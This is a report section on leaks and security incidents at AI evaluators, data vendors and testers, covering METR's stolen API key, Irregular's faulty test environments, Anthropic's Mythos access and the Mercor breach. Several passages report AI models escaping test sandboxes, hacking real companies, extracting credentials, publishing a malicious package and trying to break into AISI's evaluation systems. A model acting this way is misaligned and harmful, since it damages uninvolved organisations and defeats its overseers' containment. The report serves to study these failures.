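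The breaches are not a random sample either. Verizon gathers them from its own investigators, partner organisations and public disclosures, so it misses any breach that nobody noticed. A trusted adviser quietly copying a test result is about the least likely kind of breach to be noticed.

The share of breaches that involve a third party also doesn't show how likely a breach is. If 15 of 100 breaches involve a third party one year and 15 of 50 do the next, the share doubles while the number of third-party breaches stays the same. Estimating how often evaluators leak would require counts of both leaks and evaluations, which the RUSI taskforce also lacked.

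## Incidents at AI evaluators and outside testers

Without such counts, the evidence consists of individual incidents that evaluators and their clients have described. METR gave the fullest account on 31 August 2026, when it published the details of the theft it suffered in March and its near miss in May.

### METR's stolen key

In March a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. Anyone could find the server on the web, but visitors were supposed to log in with Google. The app on it was "vibe-coded", meaning an AI wrote it from plain-language instructions. It had a fail-open flaw, so when the login check broke, it let everyone in instead of shutting everyone out. The app gave no warning, and the server stayed open for several days.

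METR suspects that the attacker found the server by searching certificate transparency lists, which are public logs of websites' security certificates, for new sites with names that suggested AI agents. Breaking in took little skill, because the attacker got the key that one agent used to reach its model by asking the agent for it. The attacker also installed a separate login key to return to the server later, then ran public models on METR's account for three weeks.

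That usage, worth about $600,000, averaged more than $28,000 a day. METR gives three reasons for not noticing sooner:

- Its evaluations routinely use enormous amounts of computing. Tests of unreleased models also produce many odd error messages, including false signs that METR has reached its usage limit, and staff had grown used to them.
- The internal dashboard did not show every user the requests that the developer was turning away because METR really had exceeded its limit.
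- The credits were free, so there was no bill to question, and METR had no way to cap spending on the key.

Staff eventually realised that no evaluation could explain the rise in usage and traced it to the researcher's server. METR then cut off all the researcher's access, replaced the keys, wiped the researcher's laptop and told the developer.

The attacker took one key, which gave access only to models that any customer could pay to use. The login check and usage monitoring had both failed, but the separation of access between researchers limited the damage. This researcher had no access to private models or their results, so the server held none to steal. METR has since tightened its rules on putting its keys on machines it does not own. It calls the incident a near miss, but this was a small leak of model access because an intruder did obtain a key.

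A thief who had copied a folder of results from a similar server would have used no credits for METR to notice.

### METR's exposed transcripts

In early May METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it. The hackers used AI agents to search its public systems for weaknesses, tested large numbers of stolen passwords on its login services, scanned each new service as it went online and tried to trick staff into giving up their credentials. METR switched off nearly all its public services and its staff's access to sensitive data while it worked out how far the attack had gone.

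METR had unintentionally let outsiders send their own queries to the database through one of the public services, a transcript viewer. By default, queries returned only public data, but a bug meant they could also return unpublished evaluation data. That data included some outputs from private models because of the filing mistake described earlier.

METR took the opening offline with everything else, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug. METR closed the opening again and paid the researcher a reward.

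Based on the hackers' behaviour, METR believes nobody took these outputs. The hackers had tried the opening in passing, before METR knew about them. To get the sensitive transcripts, they would have had to discover the bug, work out which transcripts mattered and download them, all without triggering an error message. They also did not try again after METR restored the service. This is a good argument about these hackers, but it is less reassuring about anyone else who might have found the bug. METR has since extended its logging of database queries, which suggests its earlier records had gaps, though not necessarily here.

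In May, both the restriction to public data and the separation of private-model data from the rest failed. The opening was read-only, so an intruder could not have used it to alter results. Otherwise, METR was lucky that the hackers moved on and that the person who found the bug chose to report it. METR now keeps its public applications in a separate environment from its internal systems, so that a mistake in a public service cannot expose internal data.

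The accounts of both incidents come from METR itself. Calif, a security consultancy that works for METR, validated METR's findings on the March theft and did its own search for further damage. METR also showed its account to several of the AI companies it works with and made minor wording changes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* describes the same events but draws on METR's account, so it is not independent confirmation. An evaluator has an interest in telling clients that it lost nothing sensitive, but METR volunteered some embarrassing details that few outsiders could have known, such as that it had restored the faulty service.

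### Irregular's faulty test environment

A fault at one evaluator can affect several developers. Irregular, a company with offices in Israel and the United States, tests the hacking abilities of unreleased models. In a typical exercise, the model must break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of text. In several exercises in 2026, the model was told it had no internet access, but the test machines were online. In one scenario, the fictional company also had the same name as a real website, and several models broke into that website.

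The incidents harmed organisations that had nothing to do with the tests, but they did not leak test results. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports no evidence that any customer's data got out. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes four runs in which its model extracted credentials from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

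Irregular used the same scenario for several clients, so the same fault affected competing companies that shared no systems. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) names Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* adds Google, whose model broke into three companies in May.

The earliest known break-in was in January, but the developers appear not to have noticed any of the break-ins until July. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from one of its own test environments, in an incident that did not involve Irregular. This disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 old evaluation runs. Anthropic identified its first three cases on 24 July and told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular alerted OpenAI two days later, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI therefore seems to have learned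 of the problem involving Irregular because of Anthropic's search.

The delay was partly because the break-ins were rare. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. Ordinary security software is little help in finding them because the log of a hacking test is full of attacks that are part of the test.

If the fault had exposed stored transcripts, results from up to four developers could have leaked at once, as in the earlier calculation about a shared database. An internet connection could also let results out directly. In another case Anthropic describes, its model published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 outside systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. A model with that kind of access could also publish the text of its own test.

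OpenAI reports a similar case from July, in which its model reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. This happened during an evaluation at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately allowed internet access. The token was not a test result, but it passed from one company's agent to another's without any person sending it.

### Two earlier leaks by testers

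METR's and Irregular's incidents came from mistakes and intruders. In two older cases, people with legitimate access appear to have shared it on purpose.

One is the LLaMA leak mentioned earlier. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people had already downloaded them and could run the models on their own machines.

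OpenAI had given hundreds of artists early access to Sora, its video generator, to try it out and give feedback. On 26 November 2024 a group of them put up a page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, that let anyone make videos with Sora. In an open letter they complained that the company was using artists as unpaid testers and publicity. OpenAI shut off access after about three hours, which it could do because the model's weights had never left its servers.

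The testers leaked weights in the LLaMA case and access in the Sora case. Neither incident exposed evaluation results, although members of the public could test Sora for three hours and judge it for themselves. A leaked result would be more like the LLaMA weights, because the owner cannot take it back once someone has read it. But a leaked score usually loses most of its value when the developer releases the model, whereas the LLaMA weights remained usable.

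### The search for a leaked result

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a third-party evaluator or government institute leaking pre-deployment results, though a few incidents come close. A small leak at a private evaluator could easily have escaped public attention.

METR's exposed transcripts are the nearest case at a private evaluator. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a different kind of near miss at the institute. A configuration error had made one of its hacking tests impossible to solve. The model being tested kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI reports that no information leaked, but that the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. Rules for staff do nothing to stop a model from attempting this.

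Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026) retells an Associated Press report of another possible leak, in which an unnamed US official said that Anthropic's Mythos model had found weaknesses in sensitive government computer systems during a test. This was not necessarily a leak, even though the information sounds confidential. Officials often brief reporters anonymously with their superiors' approval, and a senator had described similar findings at a hearing on 11 June. Anthropic had also announced the model in April, so its existence was already public.

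### Why leaks may go unreported

The owner of a result may never find out that it has leaked. When Anthropic's models broke into other organisations, neither of the two that Anthropic first managed to reach had noticed the intrusion. Even a deliberate search can miss a case. Anthropic overlooked the January break-in when it first went through its records, and found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. But it was looking for models that had reached the internet, so the search would not have revealed an employee who had emailed a score to a friend.

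Those who do notice an incident may decide it is too small to announce. Willison (2026), in *20 posts tagged "accidental-cyberattacks"*, recounts that Google knew about three break-ins by its model in July but confirmed them only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Google's reasons were that the intrusions had done no harm and that its model had stopped once it determined the systems were real. By that standard, a company could also keep quiet about a leaked score that nobody had visibly misused.

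Evaluators have further reasons to delay disclosure. METR published its account more than five months after the March theft, and its progress report for March to June mentions neither incident. That report summarizes research for METR's supporters, so the omission doesn't necessarily mean METR was hiding them, but anyone counting public incidents in July would have found none at METR. Irregular withheld its account until the affected clients had commented. An evaluator that loses results from an unreleased model has an even stronger reason to stay silent, because announcing the loss would reveal that the model exists and that the evaluator has been testing it.

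Clients may not hear about a problem either. A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, argues that most contracts oblige a tester to notify a client only when an incident touches that client's own work, for example by exposing its data or passwords. A tester that finds a fault during one client's test may therefore not warn its other clients. Old logs may also have expired by then, leaving the tester unable to tell whose tests were affected. This is one contributor's view of common practice, not a survey of contracts, but Irregular's case shows why the gap would matter.

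Even after an announcement, the number of incidents can be unclear. Irregular attributes the public cases to a single scenario and says they are not materially separate incidents, but Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three cases. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objects that several incidents can share one root cause. The same events can be counted as one incident or as at least nine, and Irregular gave no total. AISI was more precise about its own July evaluation, in which it found 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 attempts and named the models that took them.

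Government institutes may become harder to observe, because an agency barred from publishing its results is unlikely to disclose that some have leaked. Hindustan Times reported in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* that in June 2026 White House officials told the US testing centre to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out a new executive order. The centre was still testing models internally.

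The more often leaks become public, the more strongly the lack of confirmed cases suggests that few have happened. Suppose that someone notices one leak in five and half of those become public, so each leak has a 10% chance of becoming public. If ten leaks had happened independently, the chance that none became public would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With 30 leaks, it would be only about 4%, so the lack of confirmed cases would be good evidence against a number that high. But if only one leak in 100 became public, there would be about a 74% chance that none of the 30 did.

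## Incidents at AI companies' vendors and data contractors

AI developers also pay vendors to write training data, grade models' answers and carry out tests. The vendors give much of this work to individual contractors, and several vendors serve competing developers. Journalists have documented clearer leaks at these vendors than at evaluators, but the leaks involved model access and training material rather than pre-deployment test results.

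### The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose draft announcement Fortune had obtained in March. Anthropic considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public, so it offered access only to selected organisations, for defensive work, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself, and around 40 other organisations.

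Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed source and documents, and the group gave it screenshots and a live demonstration.

An extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* gives the source's account of how the group got in. The forum is a channel on the chat service Discord whose members look for information about unreleased models, partly by using bots to search sites such as GitHub for details that developers have left unsecured. The source had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software through contract work evaluating those models for another company. To find Mythos, the group guessed its online location from the format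 Anthropic had used for other models. The source said that a breach at Mercor, which supplies training data, had revealed that format.

A correct guess should not have been enough to gain access, because a well-designed system checks who is asking and then whether that person may use the requested model. The contractor's access would have passed the first check, so the second was probably missing or too broad. This explanation relies on the source's account, and Anthropic has not publicly explained what failed.

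The stolen Mercor data may also have mattered less than some headlines implied. Bloomberg's source attributed only the format of the models' location names to the Mercor breach, although breached.company's *Mythos Inside* (2026) says the group entered through Mercor's "backdoor". Someone who evaluated Anthropic's models for a living had probably seen that format already. Bloomberg withheld the name of the company that had provided the access.

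Anthropic confirmed much less than the source claimed. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and that it had no evidence of any effect on its own systems or of activity beyond that vendor's environment. It did not confirm the guess or the link to Mercor. The demonstration is good evidence that the group could use Mythos, but other parts of the story rely on the source's word, and a group like this has reason to present itself as harmless and well connected. The source said the group had avoided hacking tasks and built simple websites so that Anthropic would not notice. The source also claimed access to many other unreleased Anthropic models, but no published account describes a demonstration of those.

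The evidence favours 7 April as the date an unauthorized group gained access to Anthropic's Mythos, but published accounts disagree. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* (2026) reports that the group gave 7 April, which matches the date of Anthropic's announcement. breached.company puts both the launch and the access on 10 April, but the launch was three days earlier. Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*, writes in one place that the access came "just days after" the limited release and in another that it came on the same day.

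It is also unclear whether the contractor's job had ended. The website breached.company claims that the credentials "still functioned", which suggests that Anthropic or the vendor had failed to withdraw them, but this is not in the Bloomberg extract. An expiry date on the access might have prevented the leak if the job had ended, but not if the contractor was still evaluating models.

In late April, VKTR noted that Anthropic had not confirmed how the group got in, whether the group's access had been cut off, or whether anyone had used the model's offensive abilities. Anthropic does not appear to have published any findings since.

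In *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, considered a leak almost inevitable and said that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. If 2,000 people had access and each independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of sharing it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 86%. But the group reportedly got in through a contractor who evaluated models, not through a Glasswing partner, so a shorter list of partners might have made no difference. Lindner also said that China must already have breached the model, but his only evidence was how easily the Discord group had done it.

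This was a leak of access to a restricted model. Anyone who can use such a model can also test it, so the group could have produced its own pre-deployment results without stealing an evaluator's. The contractor also had permission to access evaluation software, which may have contained test material, but there is no published account of the group obtaining any.

Anthropic's statement referred to "a report", which suggests the company learned of the access from journalists. METR caught the thief because $600,000 worth of usage was eventually large enough to notice. Usage by a few people building simple websites would be much harder to notice.

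Official tallies can also miss a case like this. The OECD's public database of AI harms has an AI-generated entry, *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*, which classes the case as a "hazard" rather than an "incident" because no actual harm had followed. A count of incidents in that database would therefore leave out one of the best-documented leaks in the field.

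### The Mercor breach

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to produce training data for AI developers. The attackers reached it through LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. Particle.news' *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM Supply-Chain Breach* reports that they stole a LiteLLM maintainer's credentials and used them to publish two altered versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. The versions stayed there for about 40 minutes.

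Forty minutes was long enough to affect many companies. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that programs typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day. At three million a day, there would be about 83,000 downloads in 40 minutes, though many would be of an older, safe version. The altered versions collected passwords and keys from the machines that installed them. Mercor told its staff on 31 March 2026 that the attack had affected its systems "along with thousands of other organizations worldwide". It has not publicly explained how the attackers got from LiteLLM to its own data.

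An evaluator could easily have been among the victims, since it also needs software that connects its tests to several developers' models.

A group using the name Lapsus$ then offered to sell what it said was Mercor's data. According to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach Puts AI Industry Secrets* (2026), the group offered a database of more than 200 gigabytes, nearly a terabyte of source code and three terabytes of video and other files. Samples the group published appeared to include Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems.

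Researchers doubted that the sellers were the original Lapsus$, a well-known extortion gang, because many criminals now use its name. They attributed the LiteLLM attack to a newer group, TeamPCP. Nolan cites researchers who believed TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$, so the thief and the seller may have been different groups.

Nobody has publicly established which client information leaked. Mercor confirmed the attack but did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the hackers' claims. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) describes the exposed material as including developers' training methods. In *Explained* (2026), the security company Halborn treats the loss of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic data as fact and warns that knowing how OpenAI collects its data could help attackers corrupt it. Neither article provides confirmation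 from a client. WIRED wrote that it was unclear whether the data would meaningfully help a competitor.

The Mythos case may be the best public evidence that somebody used client information from Mercor. If so, the naming format would help trace the information to Mercor, but only weakly, because the contractor could have learned the format at work. The timing at least fits, with a week between Mercor's message to staff and the group's first use of Mythos.

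Mercor's clients reacted differently:

- Meta paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to two of WIRED's sources.
- OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated how the breach might have exposed its training data. It said that the incident did not affect its users' data.
- Anthropic did not immediately reply to WIRED. The Next Web reports that it investigated too.

Contractors on Meta's projects could no longer log hours, and Mercor did not tell them exactly why. A project leader told the Slack channel for one project, Chordus, only that the company was "reassessing the project scope". Chordus taught Meta's models to check their answers against several internet sources. WIRED published the project's name and purpose, so the response to one leak led to a second, small but undisputed leak about what a client was working on.

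The breach also led to a class action on behalf of more than 40,000 people. Even so, Mercor's business seems to have recovered quickly. Investors had valued the company at $10 billion in October 2025. By July 2026 it was in early talks about an investment at a $20 billion valuation, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). Dina writes that Mercor lost Meta as a customer because of the breach, but lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as customers.

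A vendor that can lose a client's secrets and still double its value has limited financial reason to pay for better security. But clients may have forgiven Mercor partly because the attack came through software that thousands of companies used. They might have been less patient with a vendor that had left its files unprotected.

### Working documents at Surge AI and Scale AI

In 2025 journalists found that two of Mercor's competitors had made documents viewable by anyone who had the link. This setting is convenient for a company with thousands of temporary workers, because nobody has to maintain a list of readers or give each newcomer an account. But a worker can forward the link to anyone, and it still works after the worker has left. The owner may also be unable to tell who has read the document.

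Surge AI hires contractors through a subsidiary, DataAnnotation.Tech, to train chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude. In July 2025, the magazine Inc. reported that it had found Surge's safety guidelines in a public Google document (*Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public*). The guidelines told workers how chatbots should handle medical advice, sexual content, violence and hate speech. Surge had last updated them on 16 July 2024, about a year earlier.

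Business Insider followed on 23 July with a report on a spreadsheet from another part of Surge's work, which listed websites that workers should use or avoid while refining Anthropic's models. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* counts more than 120 approved sites, including Harvard, Bloomberg and the Mayo Clinic. The New York Times and Reddit were on the list to avoid. The spreadsheet was in an open Google Drive folder until Business Insider alerted the company.

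Anthropic said that Surge had created the spreadsheet without its involvement. beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI* reproduces a statement in which a spokesperson said, "We were unaware of its existence until today". A developer that shares its files carefully can still be exposed this way, because the vendor writes its own documents about the client's work. The same could happen at an evaluator's contractor. The penetration tester in the invented case might summarize the repair-job trick for a colleague without the evaluator or the developer knowing that the summary existed.

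Business Insider reviewed dozens of Scale AI's open files in June 2025 and found confidential training material for rival clients Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, along with private email addresses. Watsoo adds that some files listed contractors' pay. A contractor called the system "incredibly janky".

Ticong (2025) notes in *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* that outsiders could edit some of the files as well as read them. If an outsider changed the instructions for grading a model's answers, workers might follow the altered version and the client would pay for bad data. Nobody has reported that this happened.

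Scale said it was investigating and had switched off public sharing for documents in its system. Watsoo found no evidence that the open files had caused a breach, but that finding is reassuring only about hackers. Journalists, whom the clients would have wanted to exclude, read the files at both companies, so these cases were leaks of training material even if no rival opened a file.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

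A vendor can also become a risk to its clients without a security failure. In June 2025 Meta agreed to buy 49% of Scale. *Scale AI used public Google Docs for confidential work with Meta, xAI* (2025) gives the price as $14.8 billion, while other accounts give $14.3 billion. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, was to join Meta to lead a new "superintelligence" lab.

Meta, a competitor of Scale's other clients, now owned part of their vendor. A client's orders can reveal its plans even if the vendor never shares the client's files. For example, if a developer suddenly asks for 5,000 worked problems in organic chemistry, the vendor can infer which skill the developer wants its next model to have. Wang would also take what he remembered about Scale's clients to Meta.

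Reuters reported that month that Google, then Scale's largest customer, planned to end its work with the company, and that other rivals of Meta were also pulling back. These customers reportedly feared that Scale's work for them would expose their research plans to Meta. There is no public evidence that Scale passed a client's information to Meta. The fear may not explain every departure, since OpenAI had reportedly begun reducing its work with Scale months before the deal.

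The clients' reaction resembles what Aobdia found about auditors, which companies are reluctant to share with a rival. This reaction could matter for evaluation too, because Scale also makes tests such as DualChem. Even if a developer that owns part of a test maker never sees the questions, its competitors have to trust that this is so.

Employees who change companies are sometimes accused of taking documents with them. In September 2025 Scale sued its competitor Mercor and Eugene Ling, a former Scale executive who had joined Mercor the month before. According to Axios' *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (2025), Scale alleged that Ling had downloaded more than 100 confidential documents, including strategies for a large customer, and shared them with Mercor. These are a competitor's claims, and they concern business plans, not test results.

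### The cases by route

| Case | Route | Information | Recipient | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Contractor's credentials and a guessed location | Model access | Members of a Discord channel | Strong for the access, which the group demonstrated; weak for the method and the Mercor link |
| Mercor, March 2026 | Intrusion through altered software | Company records, possibly clients' training material | Unidentified hackers and perhaps buyers | Strong for the intrusion, which Mercor confirmed; weak for what clients lost |
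| Surge AI guidelines, July 2025 | Open document | Training material | Journalists, possibly others | Strong for the exposure; no known misuse |
| Surge AI website list, July 2025 | Open document | Training material | Journalists, possibly others | Strong for the exposure; Anthropic could not validate the contents |
| Scale AI files, June 2025 | Open documents, some editable | Training material, email addresses and pay details | Journalists, possibly others | Strong for the exposure; no known misuse |
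| Meta's stake in Scale AI, June 2025 | Ownership change | Rival clients' research plans | Meta, as clients feared | Reports of fear only |
| Scale AI's suit against Mercor, September 2025 | Departing employee | Customer strategy documents | Mercor, as Scale alleges | Allegation in a lawsuit |

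## Disputed disclosures between AI companies, staff and evaluators

Nobody seriously argues that the Discord group was entitled to use Mythos. Other disclosures are harder to classify because the people involved disagree about who was allowed to have the information.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. All three deny sharing anything confidential with anyone outside the company. OpenAI suspected a leak of its models' internal designs, which would fall in the most sensitive category of METR's scheme. No test results are known to be involved.

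The background is a disagreement over "chain of thought", the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. Safety researchers read it to learn why a model did something, and Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper urging developers to preserve it. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal investigation, gives the fullest timeline:

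- **Summer 2026.** Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal asking companies not to build models that write down less of their reasoning. By August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar one. Balesni says he removed company secrets and had OpenAI's permission to discuss it with Greenblatt.
- **August.** METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact. METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.
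- **1 September.** The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused". Within weeks the company was investigating a leak.
- **Late September.** Investigators asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete themselves. About a week later OpenAI dismissed all three.

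OpenAI has not said which information the three fired researchers mishandled. In a statement reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), it cited "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. It also said the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

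The researchers say they never received a written explanation. Korbak says the company objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says it told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says she lost her job for opening an executive's email. She had once needed access to that inbox, had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and reported herself after opening a sensitive message by mistake. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the access was not the problem, so it is unclear what the company thinks Wang did wrong.

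In an open letter on 8 October, the three said they had not been The Information's source and had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to reporters, but his denial does not cover whether he had received any. METR, which has since hired him, declined to comment on the dismissals but said it takes confidentiality seriously.

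Greenblatt's two roles make the case hard to judge. He was entitled to information about the Hugging Face attack as METR's contractor, but he had no evident right, as a campaigner against opaque designs, to learn how OpenAI's next model worked. Investigators relied on the agents' written reasoning to understand the attack, and a conversation about why that reasoning was hard to follow could easily turn to the model's design. Balesni's proposal raises a similar difficulty. OpenAI may have let him talk to Greenblatt, but somebody still had to decide which details were secret, and even when those details are carefully removed from a proposal, readers can sometimes infer that its author has seen the design it warns against.

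The disappearing messages are weak evidence of leaking by themselves. Korbak calls them basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a given employee leaked, and that 95% of leakers use disappearing messages. If 80% of innocent employees also use them, learning that the employee does raises the chance to only about 12%. If only 20% of innocent employees use them, the chance rises to about 35%. The setting also deletes messages that might have cleared an innocent employee. OpenAI says that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the sole reason for the dismissals.

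There is no public proof that confidential information left the company through these three researchers, or that OpenAI punished them for their views on safety. The company had other reasons to worry about leaks. Weeks earlier, police had arrested a man for allegedly bugging its meeting rooms, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that on 29 October twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this was a firing offence. They wanted answers by 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

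OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Both sides at least agreed on which document was at issue.

### The chilling effect

The three researchers warned that their dismissal would frighten colleagues away from outside evaluators. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties. This is second-hand evidence from someone with a stake in the dispute, but better evidence would be hard to get because people who are afraid to speak rarely do so publicly. OpenAI replied that it does not dismiss anyone for raising concerns and that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company would have said this whether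 or not it meant it.

The letter also asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Anthropic has such a rule, under which its staff should share information with METR except in listed categories. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research in November came closer to one. According to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), Apollo's staff may discuss confidential matters only with authorised employees, and the two sides must keep a record of formal conversations. Under such rules, an employee would know whether a Signal chat was allowed.

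They also give the company more control over what evaluators learn. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi recounts that all three dismissed researchers objected to the November agreements because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators employee-like access.

By early December Apollo was complaining too. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote publicly that OpenAI had narrowed the whole assessment to one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented an initial offer while talks were still under way, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither has named a request that OpenAI refused. This dispute is about access and involves no alleged leak, but it shows why an evaluator might welcome informal conversations with employees that the company would rather prevent.

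### FrontierMath and its contributors

The FrontierMath dispute concerns test questions that the evaluator, Epoch AI, deliberately gave to the developer, OpenAI. Epoch, a research group, released FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of unpublished problems written by expert mathematicians. The best models then solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%, and Epoch updated its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's funding. In January 2025 a user of the forum LessWrong complained that many of the mathematicians had not known about the funding.

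Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the funding, or OpenAI's access to much of the material, until around the time of o3's launch. Epoch had told some contributors that an AI company was involved, but not consistently and without naming it. He called this a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. Under the contract, Epoch was authorised to give OpenAI the problems but would have been leaking if it had told the mathematicians it was doing so. The mathematicians complained that they might have decided differently about contributing if they had known.

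Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company had downloaded the problems long after it had finalized o3's training data. Outsiders could not check either statement.

Epoch then explained publicly that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. Epoch was preparing a held-out set of 50 for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. This is weaker than hiding the questions, because a developer that has them could pay mathematicians to solve them. Fifty problems are also too few to expose modest cheating. Suppose a model can honestly solve 25% of the problems and has memorised the answers to a tenth of the other 250. It would score about 32.5% on those and 25% on the held-out set, but chance alone often produces a gap that large between sets of these sizes.

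When Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%, compared with 25% in OpenAI's own test. The drop is poor evidence of training on the answers, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing power on a different selection of problems.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access before they took part. For Tier 4, a harder set of 48 problems, it gave OpenAI 28 and held out 20. In January 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 5 of the 28 shared problems and 10 of the 20 held-out ones. A model trained on the shared problems should have done better on them, so this result is evidence against cheating, at least with that model. The double-blind testing that Google tried in August 2026 would make such comparisons unnecessary.

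### A GPT-4 tester and the board

An older dispute involved pre-deployment results. Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur and podcast host, tested GPT-4 for OpenAI in late 2022, months before its release. He told the story a year later on his podcast, *The Cognitive Revolution*, after OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman.

He said the early model was far more capable than anything public and would help with almost any request. He thought the safeguards were weak and the testing programme was too small and poorly guided. He asked a few friends in AI safety for advice, then took his concerns to a member of OpenAI's board, who had not tried the model. The board member later told him that OpenAI believed he had been indiscreet, and the company removed him from the programme.

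OpenAI does not appear to have published its own account, so it is unclear whether the company removed Labenz for consulting his friends, for approaching the board, or for both. His friends were outsiders with no responsibility for OpenAI. If he told them what he had found without permission, that was a leak, even if he had good reasons. Board members, however, help govern the company that owns the results. Taking findings to them may break a rule about reporting channels, but it is hard to call this a leak because the information stays within the company.

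A good argument for a strict rule against unauthorised sharing is that testers have only partial information and can misjudge how dangerous or sensitive a finding is. Labenz could not see OpenAI's other safety work, and he later said that the launch had gone better than he feared. But if managers can forbid testers to approach the board, those managers also control what the board hears about their own decisions.

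It seems reasonable to share safety findings with people who have the authority to act on them, in no more detail than they need. In the invented case, a board member would need to know about the repair-job trick but not to see all 12 transcripts, and the penetration tester's friends would need neither.

### Whistleblower protection for employees and outsiders

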